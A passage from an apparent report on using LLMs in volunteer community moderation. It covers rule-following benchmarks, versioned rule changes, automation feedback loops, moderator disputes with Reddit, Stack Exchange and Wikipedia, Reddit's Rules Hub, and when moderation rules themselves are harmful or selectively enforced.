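Even when the text does contain the evidence, a model can fail to follow the new rule. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 2,000 texts and four invented sets of rules. The sets covered comments on a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed, so esports fans could insult one another, but not over gender.

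Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 0.77 with the shopping rules, 0.63 with the news rules, 0.56 with the esports rules and 0.48 with the programming rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its average score from 0.61 to 0.66. Models sometimes ignored what the rules allowed. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a remark that a millennial couldn't deal with people in person, although its rules allowed prejudice about age.

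Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when rules permit offensive language. Their scores make this effect look stronger than it is, because the four sets of rules forbid very different amounts of the material. The shopping rules ban all insults, the most common offence in the data, while the esports rules ban only a few kinds of abuse. Precision falls when violations are rarer, even if a model follows the rules just as well. This could explain much of the drop in GPT-4.1's precision, from 0.72 with the shopping rules to 0.51 with the esports rules.

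A panel of three AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4, also supplied most of the correct answers, so Claude Sonnet 4's own scores may be too high. Zhang and colleagues' test is better evidence that models have trouble adjusting to a changed rule, because it counted how often a model got both verdicts right when two rules called for different ones. Neither study followed a community before and after a rule change.

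The second part of GMP used 1,400 texts, many of which broke several rules at once. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 found 81% of the violations in each text that broke a rule. Models did worse on rare types of violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score was 0.79 when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every type of violation counted equally, however rare.

These omissions matter when a community repeals a rule. Suppose a model removed a meme that also insulted a member, and recorded only that it broke the ban on memes. Once memes are allowed, the post will look acceptable from the record, despite the insult.

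### Changing a rule step by step

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that editing a prompt takes longer than it seems, because someone still has to write, test and try out the new wording. They offer no data, but the results above give a team good reason to test every change. No study has tried the procedure suggested here as a whole.

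Suppose the history forum allows AI-written answers if the author discloses the AI use, and its members now want to ban them except for translations. The moderators first save a dated copy of the old rules, the prompt and the name of the model, and call it version 4. The new rules become version 5, with a note on why they changed. A shared document is enough for storing the rules, but from then on the tool has to log the version number with each decision.

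The moderators then search their precedents for cases that the change affects. They might find 60, of which 40 are approvals of openly AI-written answers. Version 5 overturns these, so the team marks them and removes them from the AI's search. The other 20 are approved translations and removals for invented sources, which still stand. When a team repeals a ban, it has to check each old removal by hand, since some of those posts broke other rules too. A team can't remove cases from a fine-tuned model, so moderators should handle the affected rule themselves until someone retrains the model.

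Next, the team runs a fixed set of test cases with both versions. These are a few of them:

| Answer | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Written by ChatGPT" | Leave up | Remove |
| Author wrote it in German and says AI translated it | Leave up | Leave up |
| Well written, with real sources and no mention of AI | Leave up | Leave up |
| Ends with "Written by ChatGPT" and insults another member | Remove for the insult | Remove for both reasons |
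| Makes a cautious guess from named evidence | Leave up | Leave up |

The first case shows whether the model applies the change. The others show whether the new sentence has affected its other decisions, for instance by making it flag all good writing. The team should reuse the same cases for each version, add a few for each new rule, and run them again whenever the model's owner updates it. Running 100 cases would cost well under $2 at the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.5.

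The moderators should announce the change before it takes effect, then update the rules page, prompt, warnings and removal messages all at once. For the first two weeks, the AI could warn authors instead of holding their answers. Members may accept "Answer in your own words; you may use AI to translate them" more readily than "No AI". Leibmann and colleagues found that communities with rules that tell people what to do had more positive discussions of their moderators, though the wording may not be the cause.

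An announcement of a new rule won't reach everyone. Seven of the 15 moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' interviews said AI content had decreased after they made rules about it, but a moderator from r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that many members don't read rules and bots never do. A ban also removes some of the evidence moderators could use to enforce it, because members who used to admit to using AI now have a reason not to.

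Moderators need the old version of the rules for appeals. If someone posted an openly AI-written answer the day before the ban, version 4 applies, and the AI shouldn't remove the answer when it next scans the thread. If a new version is more lenient, the team can restore older posts on request. The team should also save the AI's verdict and stated reason at the time, since the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time someone appeals.

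### When the AI's decisions hold a norm in place

All of this assumes that the moderators know their rule has changed. Norms also shift gradually, without a vote or an announcement, and a team usually notices because its decisions start to differ from the old ones. An AI that learns from those decisions while influencing them can hide the shift.

Take answers based on family stories. Last year the history forum's moderators removed most of them, so the AI learned to recommend removal every time. The moderators have since become more tolerant, but when they are busy they accept some recommendations without thinking about them. The share of these answers that they remove is:

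removals = f + (1 − f) × p

Here f is the share of recommendations that moderators accept without judging the case, and p is the share of answers they would remove if they judged for themselves. If f is 0.5 and p is 0.4, moderators will have removed 70% of the answers in the log. A model retrained on this log would keep recommending removal, although the moderators would now leave most such answers up. With p at 0.4, moderators still remove most of the answers whenever f is above about 0.17.

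If the AI removes answers by itself, f is 1, and the log contains no evidence of the moderators' new view. Members may also stop telling family stories, so the team never sees the cases that would have made it reconsider. Neumann and colleagues add that moderators who no longer apply a rule lose the expertise they would need to revise it.

The evidence for this loop is indirect. A study of Wikipedia found that flags changed which edits people reverted, so f is probably above zero for at least some tools, but the study didn't follow what happened when a model learned from the results. Habits also persist without AI, because new moderators copy experienced ones. A model given only the written rules doesn't learn from the log, but the loop returns if the team adds recent decisions as precedents.

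The most direct check is to have moderators decide a random sample of cases without the AI. Each week, the history forum could randomly pick ten comments the AI would remove and ten it would keep, then mix them together and hide the AI's decisions. It needs this split because 20 comments picked purely at random would contain only about one violation. If two moderators judge every comment and each take 20 seconds per comment, the check takes about 13 minutes of their combined time a week.

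In three months, the sample would include 130 comments that the AI marked for removal. Suppose the moderators agreed with the AI on 117 of the 130 in spring but only 98 of 130 in autumn. That drop from 90% to 75% is unlikely to be chance. The norm may have shifted, but new moderators or a model update could have the same effect, so the team should read the cases where it disagreed with the AI. Rerunning the fixed test cases will help show whether the model has changed.

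The sample also produces about 1,000 decisions a year that the AI hasn't influenced, which is enough for a collection of precedents but too few to fine-tune a model by Zhan and colleagues' method. The log should record whether a moderator saw a recommendation before deciding, so that anyone who trains a model later can leave out the decisions made after seeing one, or give them less weight.

Moderators can also repeat an exercise from when they first recorded their rules. Once a year, each moderator decides the same invented borderline cases alone, and the team compares the answers with last year's. This can reveal a change in the moderators' judgment, even about kinds of comments that members no longer post. It won't reveal a change in members' views that the moderators don't share, so the team should sometimes ask members too, as r/CryptoCurrency did before its ban.

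Neumann and colleagues warn that communities may reword their rules to suit the AI. Moderators can also use the notes on why each rule changed to catch this. The history forum might replace "Answers must not be speculative" with "Answers must cite two sources" because its model keeps misjudging speculation. The new rule is easier to check, but it would forbid the careful reply about the village, which cites only the tithe records. If the only reason in the notes is the model's errors, the moderators should keep the old rule and stop using the model to enforce it.

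## Introducing the tool, and why moderators resist tools imposed on them

A team can stop using a model only if it has another way to enforce the rule and the power to make that choice. On large platforms, the company or foundation hosting the volunteers has often already made the choice for them. Disputes over changes imposed this way show what moderators are afraid of losing, and how a builder might introduce a tool without starting another dispute.

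### Three disputes over imposed changes

| Dispute | What the host did | What volunteers stood to lose | What they did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2023 | Charged outside developers for access to its data | Phone apps that many of them moderated with | Closed more than 8,000 subreddits | The charges stayed and most subreddits reopened |
| Stack Exchange, 2023 | Told moderators to leave up most posts they suspected AI had written | The power to enforce bans on AI-written answers | Stopped moderating for two months | The two sides negotiated a new policy |
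| Wikipedia, 2025 | Planned to test AI-written summaries above articles | Control over the first text a reader sees | Objected on a public discussion page | The host paused the test |

Reddit's dispute was about its API, the interface that lets outside software read the site and post to it. In spring 2023 the company said it would charge for heavy use from 1 July. The developer of Apollo, a popular phone app for Reddit, calculated that this would cost him about $20 million a year. Reddit exempted moderation bots, but many moderators worked on their phones and found its official app worse for the job than apps like Apollo.

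The subreddits closed on 12 June, most of them for two days. When some stayed closed, Reddit pressed their moderators to reopen. It told the moderators of r/harrypotter that staying closed was "not an option", although one moderator said members had voted for it. Some teams reopened with absurd rules, and two fashion subreddits switched to clothes from the 1700s. Others labelled their subreddits as adult content, which kept advertisements off them, and Reddit removed some of those moderators.

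Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, also suggested letting members vote moderators out. In a message described in The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears*, an employee assured moderators that no such tool existed or was planned. In July the company offered moderators weekly feedback sessions, as Peters reported in *Reddit is now inviting mods to participate in weekly ‘feedback sessions’*. By then Apollo had shut down. According to 9to5Mac, Huffman later told an interviewer that Reddit stood by the business decision but could have handled it better.

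Stack Exchange runs question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow, a site for programmers that banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022. In late May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts or suspending people in most cases where they suspected AI use, because it believed moderators were punishing innocent members. Moderators objected that their private instructions were stricter than the version the company published. They went on strike on 5 June, and the volunteers behind an important anti-spam bot stopped running it.

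The company's worry about false accusations was reasonable, because the Reddit moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed that summer had no foolproof way to detect AI text either. But the new policy left moderators with a ban they could hardly enforce. In the agreement that ended the strike in August, the two sides addressed both problems by settling which signs of AI writing moderators could act on.

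The Wikipedia dispute raised the same question of who decides, though it wasn't about a moderation tool. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a two-week test of AI-written summaries on the mobile site. Each would be labelled as unverified, and readers would have to click to open it. Editors feared that mistakes would damage the encyclopedia's reputation, and the foundation paused the test within days. Individual readers could have ignored the summaries, but the community of editors had no way to keep them off an article.

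Volunteers won concessions in two of the three disputes. Three cases are too few to establish why the outcomes differed, but the Reddit protesters were asking a company to give up revenue, and Reddit could replace them. A foundation gives up much less by pausing a two-week test.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is now trying to replace part of AutoModerator, which its moderators depend on. The main replacement is Rules Hub, which uses an LLM to judge posts and comments by a rule's intent. Reddit tested it with moderators from more than 700 communities and opened it to newly created communities on 5 August 2026. Android Authority reported that Reddit expected a wider release later in the year.

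Rules Hub gives moderators controls that a careful team would ask for. Moderators still write the rules. They also choose which ones Rules Hub enforces and whether it sends a match to the review queue, filters it or removes it, according to a Reddit statement quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). They can try a rule on older posts before switching it on, and check the logs for an explanation of what the system did.

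Reddit gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that moderators could write rules in plain language and spend less time maintaining patterns and word lists. The second is that Reddit wants communities to rely less on what it calls "invisible barriers" to newcomers. Many communities have AutoModerator block posts from new accounts or from members with little karma, a score that rises when others upvote what they post.

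The thresholds keep out genuine newcomers, but they exist to stop spam, as Stuff (2026) points out, and they work without anyone reading the post. If the history forum blocks accounts less than a week old, it stops a student with a good question, but it also stops a banned member who has opened a new account and plans to behave for a day or two. If both start with a harmless question, an LLM that reads only their posts can't tell them apart. A replacement for the threshold would need other evidence, such as signs that two accounts belong to the same person, which Reddit has and volunteers mostly don't.

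Rules Hub and two other systems, Safety Filters and Post & Comment Guidance, will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Post & Comment Guidance advises people as they write. AutoModerator's other functions will stay. Reddit has promised not to change any existing enforcement workflow until it has tested and proven the replacement in partnership with moderators.

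Some moderators doubt that this will happen soon. Scott, in *Reddit mods*, quotes one who wrote in r/modnews, where Reddit announces changes to moderation tools, that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. The moderator called AutoModerator "load bearing". Reddit's vice-president of community reportedly conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that moving communities over was still the goal. The newsletter's byline suggests that an AI wrote much of it, so the quotations may not be exact. The concession is believable, though, because Android Authority also reports that Reddit said the tool isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

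The two-of-eight figure comes from a single subreddit and measures how many rules Rules Hub can enforce, not how accurately it enforces them. Rules Hub might enforce those two rules better than AutoModerator does, but the team would still need AutoModerator for the other six. For now, adopting Rules Hub would give the volunteers a second system to maintain.

Starting with new communities avoids much of this problem, because they have no old filters to lose. But it also means the first communities to get Rules Hub in the wider release can't judge it well. A new subreddit has no older posts on which to test a rule, and its moderators have no long-used filter to compare the results with. Success there would be weak evidence that Rules Hub would work for an established community like r/AskHistorians.

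### What moderators object to

Moderators' most concrete objection is that they will lose something that works. A new tool can be better on average and still fail at the one job a team relies on. Adding a feature can also make existing work harder. When Reddit introduced AI-suggested removal reasons in March 2026, one of the top comments in the discussion called them "AI crap I have to scroll past", according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Moderators on phones complained most, because the suggestions cluttered their small screens. A builder who tests only whether the suggestions are accurate would miss this problem.

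Moderators may also worry about relying on one supplier. Alongside Rules Hub, Reddit announced that third-party apps must move to its own Developer Platform and that it would gradually restrict new requests for API access. It is spending $1 million to help developers move. It also plans to stop supporting RSS, a format that lets other software follow new posts, on 13 November 2026. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* shows that Reddit recommended a Developer Platform app to moderators who used RSS for common alerts, but offered no replacement for feeds from communities they don't moderate, such as a hostile subreddit they follow for early warning of a raid.

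Reddit's moderators have always depended on the company, which also owns AutoModerator, but going elsewhere becomes harder if every outside tool has to run on Reddit's platform. A team that dislikes Rules Hub can then choose only among alternatives that Reddit permits. A team that rents an LLM from another company has a milder version of the same problem, since that company can raise the price or withdraw the model.

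Moderators also complain about unpaid work, although few seem to be asking for wages. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, says they would probably refuse to become employees because they value their independence (Pringle, 2026, *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year*). Wong has an interest in saying so, since her company would have to pay them. But people can be content to work for free for their community and still resent testing a company's product. The test suggested earlier for a forum with eight rules takes about nine hours of volunteers' time, and a team that has to change tools must repeat it. Some teams are already short of people, and Pringle describes posts in a subreddit for recruiting moderators that often ask for about three hours a day.

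Reddit's commercial interests give moderators a reason to doubt its motives. The company earns over 80% of its revenue from logged-in users, and its share price fell 62% between January and late November 2026, partly because Google's AI answers had reduced its traffic. Wong told Pringle that Reddit wants more people to log in. New members are more likely to stay if their first posts survive, so Reddit gains when communities drop their barriers.

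The policy can still be good for communities, many of which want newcomers too. But a company might accept extra work for moderators in exchange for growth, as probably happened when r/science pinned its rules, while a tired volunteer might not. Moderators therefore have good reason to ask who sets a tool's sensitivity and whether the company can change it without telling them.

The last objection is that the host had no right to decide. r/harrypotter's moderators could point to a vote, and Wikipedia's editors expect to settle what goes into an article among themselves. Making the tool more accurate doesn't answer this objection. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Kuo and colleagues in which 26 moderators of Facebook groups discussed their work and tools. The most important thing about an automated tool was whether it left moderators in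 control of the final decision, which mattered more than its accuracy.

These objections need different answers. Nine more months of engineering might get Rules Hub from two rules to eight, but moderators would still depend on Reddit just as much. A promise to keep outside tools running would help with that dependence. When moderators say "we don't trust this," a builder should find out which problem they mean before trying to solve it.

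### Whether moderators are defending their own power

A less flattering explanation is that moderators enjoy running things. During the 2023 protest, Huffman compared them to "landed gentry", and the comparison is partly fair, since members can't vote moderators out.

Reddit has since limited how many high-traffic communities one person may moderate. Huffman, quoted in *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*, argues that distinct communities need distinct leaders. Reddit said the limit would affect only 0.1% of active moderators, but moderators interviewed for Ars Technica's *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* objected. They may have been defending their power, or they may have expected their communities to lose experienced moderators, and their objections alone don't show which.

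Rules Hub is a better test because it doesn't change moderators' formal powers. They still write the rules and choose the penalty. If they cared only about power, they would have little reason to mind how the software recognises a violation, yet they complain about that. The test is imperfect, though, because in some teams one person understands the AutoModerator settings, and a tool that anyone can configure in plain English would make that person less important.

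The moderators in Taposhi and colleagues' study seem relaxed about losing influence. They run HigherStudyAbroad, a Facebook group that helps Bangladeshi students apply to foreign universities. Two had noticed members asking fewer questions over the previous year and a half, because AI could answer the basic ones. Several welcomed this, and one said he had no issue with people finding answers without the group. If status were their main reward, we would expect them to mind. But people rarely tell an interviewer that they volunteer for status, and these moderators still decide what 226,900 members may post.

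Some moderators probably resist a new tool to protect their position, some because the tool has real faults, and some for both reasons. If a moderator says the tool misses six rules, the builder can check that without knowing whether the moderator is also protecting a position.

### Whether moderators dislike automation

Volunteer moderators also use and defend automated tools, so these disputes shouldn't be read as hostility to automation. The moderator who called AutoModerator "load bearing" was defending an automatic tool. On Wikipedia, bots have detected vandalism since at least 2006, and *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes automated tools as a broadly accepted part of moderation there. Some of the Stack Exchange strikers had built an anti-spam bot.

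Thirty-three subreddits took part in Reddit's test of Post Guidance, which began in the summer of the Reddit protest, about three weeks after the API charges took effect. These teams had volunteered, perhaps before the protest, so they don't represent moderators in general. Still, some moderators were willing to use a Reddit tool when trust in the company was low, and this tool enforced only the rules they gave it.

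Moderators are warier of AI that they haven't seen working. Researchers from Google's Jigsaw unit and the consultancy ReD Associates studied 13 communities on five platforms and spoke to 26 moderators and 13 members (Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, in *Collective Intelligence Online*). Many moderators didn't want to be linked to AI research, and saw researchers with ties to technology companies as bringing the risks of AI into their communities. When asked what AI might do for them, most suggested only faster filters and better spam detection.

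The researchers then invited nine moderators to a two-day workshop. On the first day, the moderators talked among themselves about their hopes and fears. On the second, they worked with engineers and tried a prototype. The researchers asked what was hard about the work and what helped, rather than what AI should do. This produced ideas about training new moderators, coordinating teams, keeping records and finding the context of a decision. One moderator from an area prone to natural disasters wanted an AI that could take over if a hurricane cut off the whole team, and didn't mind if it was overzealous for a while.

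The nine people who agreed to attend Jigsaw's workshop were probably more open to AI than most, and Jigsaw was developing a product. The change in their suggestions is still useful to builders because it came from asking about the job first.

The Bangladeshi moderators made a similar distinction. Taposhi and colleagues interviewed 17 of the group's roughly 30 volunteers, all men, between June and August 2026. The team already uses Facebook's Admin Assist to screen membership requests and decline posts that fail set criteria, and has chosen words that trigger an alert. One moderator said that more than 1,000 people sometimes ask to join, and that checking each takes 60 to 90 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 requests would take 17 to 25 hours. He wanted a way to reject 300 bot accounts at once. Another wanted short AI summaries of long posts so that he could read less before deciding.

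The moderators did not ask for help making decisions. The group bans paid promotion because its moderators can't check which businesses are honest. When a member shared notes and videos for an English exam, the post looked like advertising. Several administrators discussed it in a private chat, saw that the material was free and approved it. A filter for promotional posts might well have removed it.

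The study covered one group, which the researchers had joined before the study began. Nobody built or tested the tools that the moderators asked for. Automating a chore can also change the rest of the job. Taposhi and colleagues cite earlier research on Reddit in which automated moderation didn't replace volunteers but moved their effort from enforcing rules to the harder work of building a community. Some would call that an improvement, though it may not leave volunteers with less work.

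### Tools that communities switch on and tune

Wikipedia's experience with an earlier tool shows why letting communities choose whether to adopt a tool isn't enough. Flagged Revisions, developed by the Wikimedia Foundation and its German chapter, shows readers the latest version of an article that a trusted editor has approved, instead of the newest one. German Wikipedia eventually voted to keep this as its default. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) reports that some smaller communities asked the developers to let them show the newest version instead.

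English Wikipedia already had software for finding vandalism and administrators who could temporarily lock an article, so its editors had to look for a job that the new tool did better. They settled on articles that people seldom edit but often vandalise, and some still objected that the tool helped only after the damage had started. The 2024 study concludes that communities are hard to persuade to adopt a disruptive tool without evidence that it outperforms what they have. But *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) noted that very little was known about how well Flagged Revisions worked, although large Wikipedias had been using it for years.

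The foundation took a different approach with its next tool, Automoderator (unrelated to Reddit's AutoModerator). A machine-learning model scores each new edit, and the software undoes those above a threshold that each community sets for itself. Albon, who worked on the tool at the foundation, recalls that Turkish Wikipedia's threshold was about 0.985 on a scale that ends at 1, so the software acted only when the model's score was close to certainty. A higher threshold means fewer wrongly undone edits but more vandalism left for people to find.

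Volunteers could test how a prototype would affect their wiki before the foundation had finished the software, and the developers learned from these tests whether people thought it reliable enough to use. When Turkish Wikipedia prepared to adopt the software, a developer told the community to create its settings page but leave the function that checks edits switched off, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. This let the community discuss the settings and the wording of the messages before the software checked any edits. Someone in the same discussion warned that bots like this often catch well-meaning people who edit clumsily.

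Wikimedia Phabricator also says that patrollers, the editors who check recent changes, needed to see the current configuration and know when somebody changed it. The developers chose a system that keeps a public history of every change. If wrong reverts suddenly double, a patroller can look up whether an administrator lowered the threshold the day before. A moderator could not check this on a platform where the company tunes the model privately.

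The Wikimedia Phabricator plan set modest targets for Automoderator, including a baseline accuracy of 90% and adoption by two projects by mid-2024. It also aimed for another editor to respond to 90% of reports that Automoderator had wrongly undone an edit. That last target is worth copying because it measures whether anyone deals with the mistakes. The plan listed eight bots, including ClueBot NG, that volunteers already ran on nine Wikipedias, so the developers knew which tools theirs would have to beat.

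Leaving the choice to each community works less well for small Wikipedias, which have few volunteers to fight vandalism, let alone to build and test software against it. Another Wikimedia Phabricator task describes wikis with so few active administrators that nobody may have the time or knowledge to set up Automoderator. Editors from elsewhere do much of the anti-vandalism work on these wikis, and they wanted to run the tool there under the control of trusted volunteers who work across many projects. This gives local editors less say than a vote would, but it may be the best option for a wiki with two active editors. If such a wiki grows, its own editors should be able to take over the settings.

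Communities can also run the evaluation themselves. *CivilServant* (2018) introduced software that lets moderators test a policy in a randomised experiment and repeat tests that other communities have run. The r/science experiment with pinned rules grew out of this work. Members discussed the results in public debriefings, and the experiments influenced moderators' practices, community policies and further tests by communities and platforms. This shows that volunteers will use results from tests they helped to run, including tests of their own habits. But these communities had chosen to take part, so evidence might not persuade a hostile team.

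### A plan for introducing the tool

No study has compared ways of introducing an AI moderation tool, so the plan below is a judgement based on these disputes and on the tools that communities accepted.

The history forum's moderators start by listing everything their current tools do, including minor functions such as phone alerts. Everyone who works the review queue adds to the list, because the person who chose the software may not know what others use it for. The team then decides whether it wants a trial. If most of the people who would have to use the tool say no, the builder should stop and ask what else would help them.

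If they agree, the AI judges new comments for four weeks but doesn't hold or report any, and moderators don't see its verdicts while they work. The forum must still tell members before the trial begins, because an outside company may receive their comments even if the AI never acts on them. Some members may object more to this sharing of their comments than to the moderation.

Earlier tests asked whether the model was good enough. This one should compare it with the tools it would replace, on the same comments. Two moderators check a sample without knowing which tool flagged what, and the forum publishes a table like this invented one:

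| Rule | Violations in the sample | Present filter: caught, false alarms | AI: caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insults aimed at members | 40 | 18, 9 | 34, 14 |
| No answers that consist only of a link | 25 | 25, 1 | 22, 3 |
| Answers must not be speculative | 30 | 0, 0 | 6, 41 |

The AI is worth using for insults, where it catches 16 more violations with five more false alarms. The old filter is better at finding bare links, so the forum keeps it. For speculation, the AI would give moderators 47 comments to read to find six violations, and they would probably do better without it. The published results should also include the time moderators spent on the trial and the share of newcomers' acceptable comments that the AI flagged. The forum can describe errors in general terms if quoting a comment would embarrass its author or teach spammers how to avoid detection.

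After two weeks for questions, the forum votes on one specific power: "May the AI hold comments that it judges to be insults until a moderator checks them, for the next three months?" If the ballot asked whether members "support AI moderation", the team could treat a yes as permission for almost anything. Moderators and members should both have to approve, since moderators will do the extra work and members will have their comments held. Only accounts that posted before the announcement can vote, to keep outsiders from flooding the poll. That rule excludes future newcomers, who may suffer most of the false alarms, so the ballot should state the AI's error rate on newcomers' comments next to its overall error rate.

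If a small forum gets only 30 votes from 5,000 members, the moderators shouldn't claim that the community has decided. They can treat the result as advice and give more attention to the reasons people write than to the vote count.

The permission ends after three months unless both groups renew it, so the people who want to keep the tool have to seek renewal. Without that limit, a critic would have to campaign against something everyone had got used to. Any moderator can switch the tool off at once if it goes wrong, but the team must decide together to switch it back on.

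The forum should also test whether it can stop using the AI by turning it off for two days halfway through the three months. The moderators may find that nobody has updated the old word list since spring, or that the only person who understood it has left. The team should keep its rules, exceptions, precedents and logs in ordinary files that another tool can read. Maintaining the old filters alongside the new tool takes perhaps an hour a month. Some teams will decide that this isn't worth the time, but they should make that choice knowingly.

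A moderation team can keep a copy of its AutoModerator settings, but only Reddit can keep AutoModerator running. Reddit has promised to wait until replacements are "proven", without saying who will judge that. Moderators could ask Reddit to commit to running a comparison like the one in the table for each rule in each community that would have to switch, and to keeping the old filter wherever it performs better.

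## Deciding when a community's rules should not be followed

Giving moderators control over an AI tool protects them from the company that hosts them, but they can still use the tool against their members. Suppose a moderator of a large forum wants to drive out everyone who took the other side in a recent argument. Without AI, this probably takes several people, and one of them may object, as Keith did when the r/AskHistorians team removed two good answers. An assistant built only to serve local rules would do the work without objecting, so a moderator could enforce a bad rule even if nobody else was willing to help.

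The usual defence of such an assistant is that communities have a right to run themselves. This defence holds only if the moderators' rules are the community's own and the community isn't using them to harm people.

### Whether moderators speak for their members

For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (2023), Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues surveyed 798 people who had commented in that subreddit. Most liked its rules, and average support for the five rules on comments ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

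Members agreed much less with the moderators' decisions. Each member read five reported comments, chose what to do with them, and predicted what the moderators would do. The correlation between members' opinions and the moderators' decisions ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The gap was widest for the rule that direct replies must challenge the poster's view. Members expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but moderators had removed 80%. Members' predictions closely followed their own opinions, so many may have assumed that the moderators thought as they did.

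A model that copied these moderators perfectly would therefore make many decisions that members dislike, even though members support the rules. But members also disagreed with one another about 30% of the comments. On a smaller set, members differed from the original decision 30% of the time, only slightly more often than moderators who judged the same comments (26%). Much of the disagreement may come from hard cases, since the survey used only reported comments. It also reached only people who still commented there, so it missed anyone the moderators had already driven away.

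Following the majority wouldn't always be better. The least popular rule forbids accusing others of arguing in bad faith. One moderator told the researchers that the team adopted it because so many members didn't think such accusations were rude.

Public complaints are another possible measure. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024), Weld, Leibmann and colleagues used AI to classify 1.89 million posts and comments in which Reddit members discussed their own moderators. About 747,000 were negative and 175,000 positive. These counts aren't an approval rating, because few people post to thank moderators when a discussion goes smoothly, and the classifier was right only 72% of the time.

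In news communities, 48% of the discussion about moderators was negative where they removed at most 1% of content, compared with 39% where they removed 2% to 3%. In other communities, the negative share was higher where moderators removed more, at 33% compared with 26%. These are only associations, but a team shouldn't assume that members want an AI to catch every violation.

Members may not want to vote on everything either. *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025) found in surveys that communities as a whole ranked democracy among their least important values, though moderators rated it 23.6% less important than other members of the same community did. A builder could learn more by showing members 50 comments that the AI would remove and asking which should stay up. If most members would keep most of them, the moderators should have to explain the difference before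 the AI is allowed to remove anything.

### Communities that exist to do harm

A community's rules can be harmful even when its members and moderators agree on them. For example, a forum where people with anorexia encourage one another to starve might have the rule "No recovery talk". An assistant that enforced this rule accurately would delete a comment urging a member to see a doctor. The moderators might also ask it to remove posts that would attract the host's attention, which would help the forum stay online. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024) notes that extremists already use online spaces to recruit and mobilise people. Better moderation could also make their groups better organised.

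These decisions are difficult because good communities can have rules that look as bad as those of harmful ones. A forum that helps drug users avoid overdoses might forbid telling people to quit, because lectures drive away those who need advice. r/RoastMe, whose members ask to be insulted, could have the same rules page as a forum that mocks strangers' photographs.

A builder should look at what a community does and who gets hurt, as well as its rules. Harm to outsiders who never agreed to take part is the clearest reason to refuse. The members in the anorexia case joined voluntarily, but the danger to their lives is still a strong enough reason. People at the company should make this decision, because a model that sees one comment and one rule has too little information to judge the purpose of a whole community. They should review a sample of discussions before supplying the tool, and the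 community should be able to contest their decision.

An AI's refusal to help a group can matter even when the group can get around it by downloading an open-weight model. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many members of two hateful subreddits left Reddit after it banned those communities in 2015. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. Losing an AI assistant is a much smaller obstacle than losing a forum, so the effect would probably be smaller too.

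### Rules that moderators enforce against their opponents

Moderators can also abuse a reasonable rule by enforcing it selectively. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviews Justin Huang, who studied more than a hundred subreddits with two colleagues. They found that moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and that the bias wasn't limited to one side. In experiments described in Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet*, people who strongly identified with a cause deleted about 13% to 18% more opposing comments than supportive ones, compared with 0% to 9% more for people with weaker ties to the cause.

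Unequal removals don't prove bias, because one side may break the rules more often. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) studied 84,068 comments on 258 YouTube videos. Comments on right-leaning videos were more heavily moderated, but the researchers found no evidence of political bias. When Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2020) tested for moderator bias in a debate group on Ravelry, a site for knitters, they accounted for how each person posted.

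AI makes selective enforcement easier. A person who spent 20 seconds on each of 10,000 old comments would need about 55 hours to find the moderators' critics. A model could do it for about $120 at the higher price that Majumdar and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.5. A moderator could then have the AI apply the civility rule strictly to those critics and leniently to everyone else. Each removal notice would cite a real rule, and often a real violation, so a commenter who appealed might never discover that the rule was enforced selectively.

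AI could also make it easier to notice when moderators enforce rules more strictly against their critics. An assistant needs instructions, and moderators can read a prompt more easily than a colleague's motives. They can also collect 200 comments that outside judges consider equally rude, 100 of them by the team's critics. If the team removed 70 of the critics' comments and 30 of the others, rudeness can't explain the difference.

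An assistant should refuse to apply a conduct rule more strictly to named people or to one side of an argument. A community could still openly choose a side. A vegan forum can post a rule against defending eating meat, so visitors know what to expect. If its moderators remove those comments as "uncivil", they mislead both the commenters and anyone who later trains a model on the moderation log.

### Neutral rules that fall unevenly

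A rule can hurt some members more than others even if nobody intends it to. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets and found that they were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. People made similar mistakes, but they labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect.

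Identity terms cause a related problem. Dixon and colleagues showed in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) that "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in comments generally. A model trained on such data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and flag people who are only describing themselves. The classifiers in this research are much older than today's LLMs, so the finding is a reason to test current models for this bias, but it isn't evidence of how often they fail.

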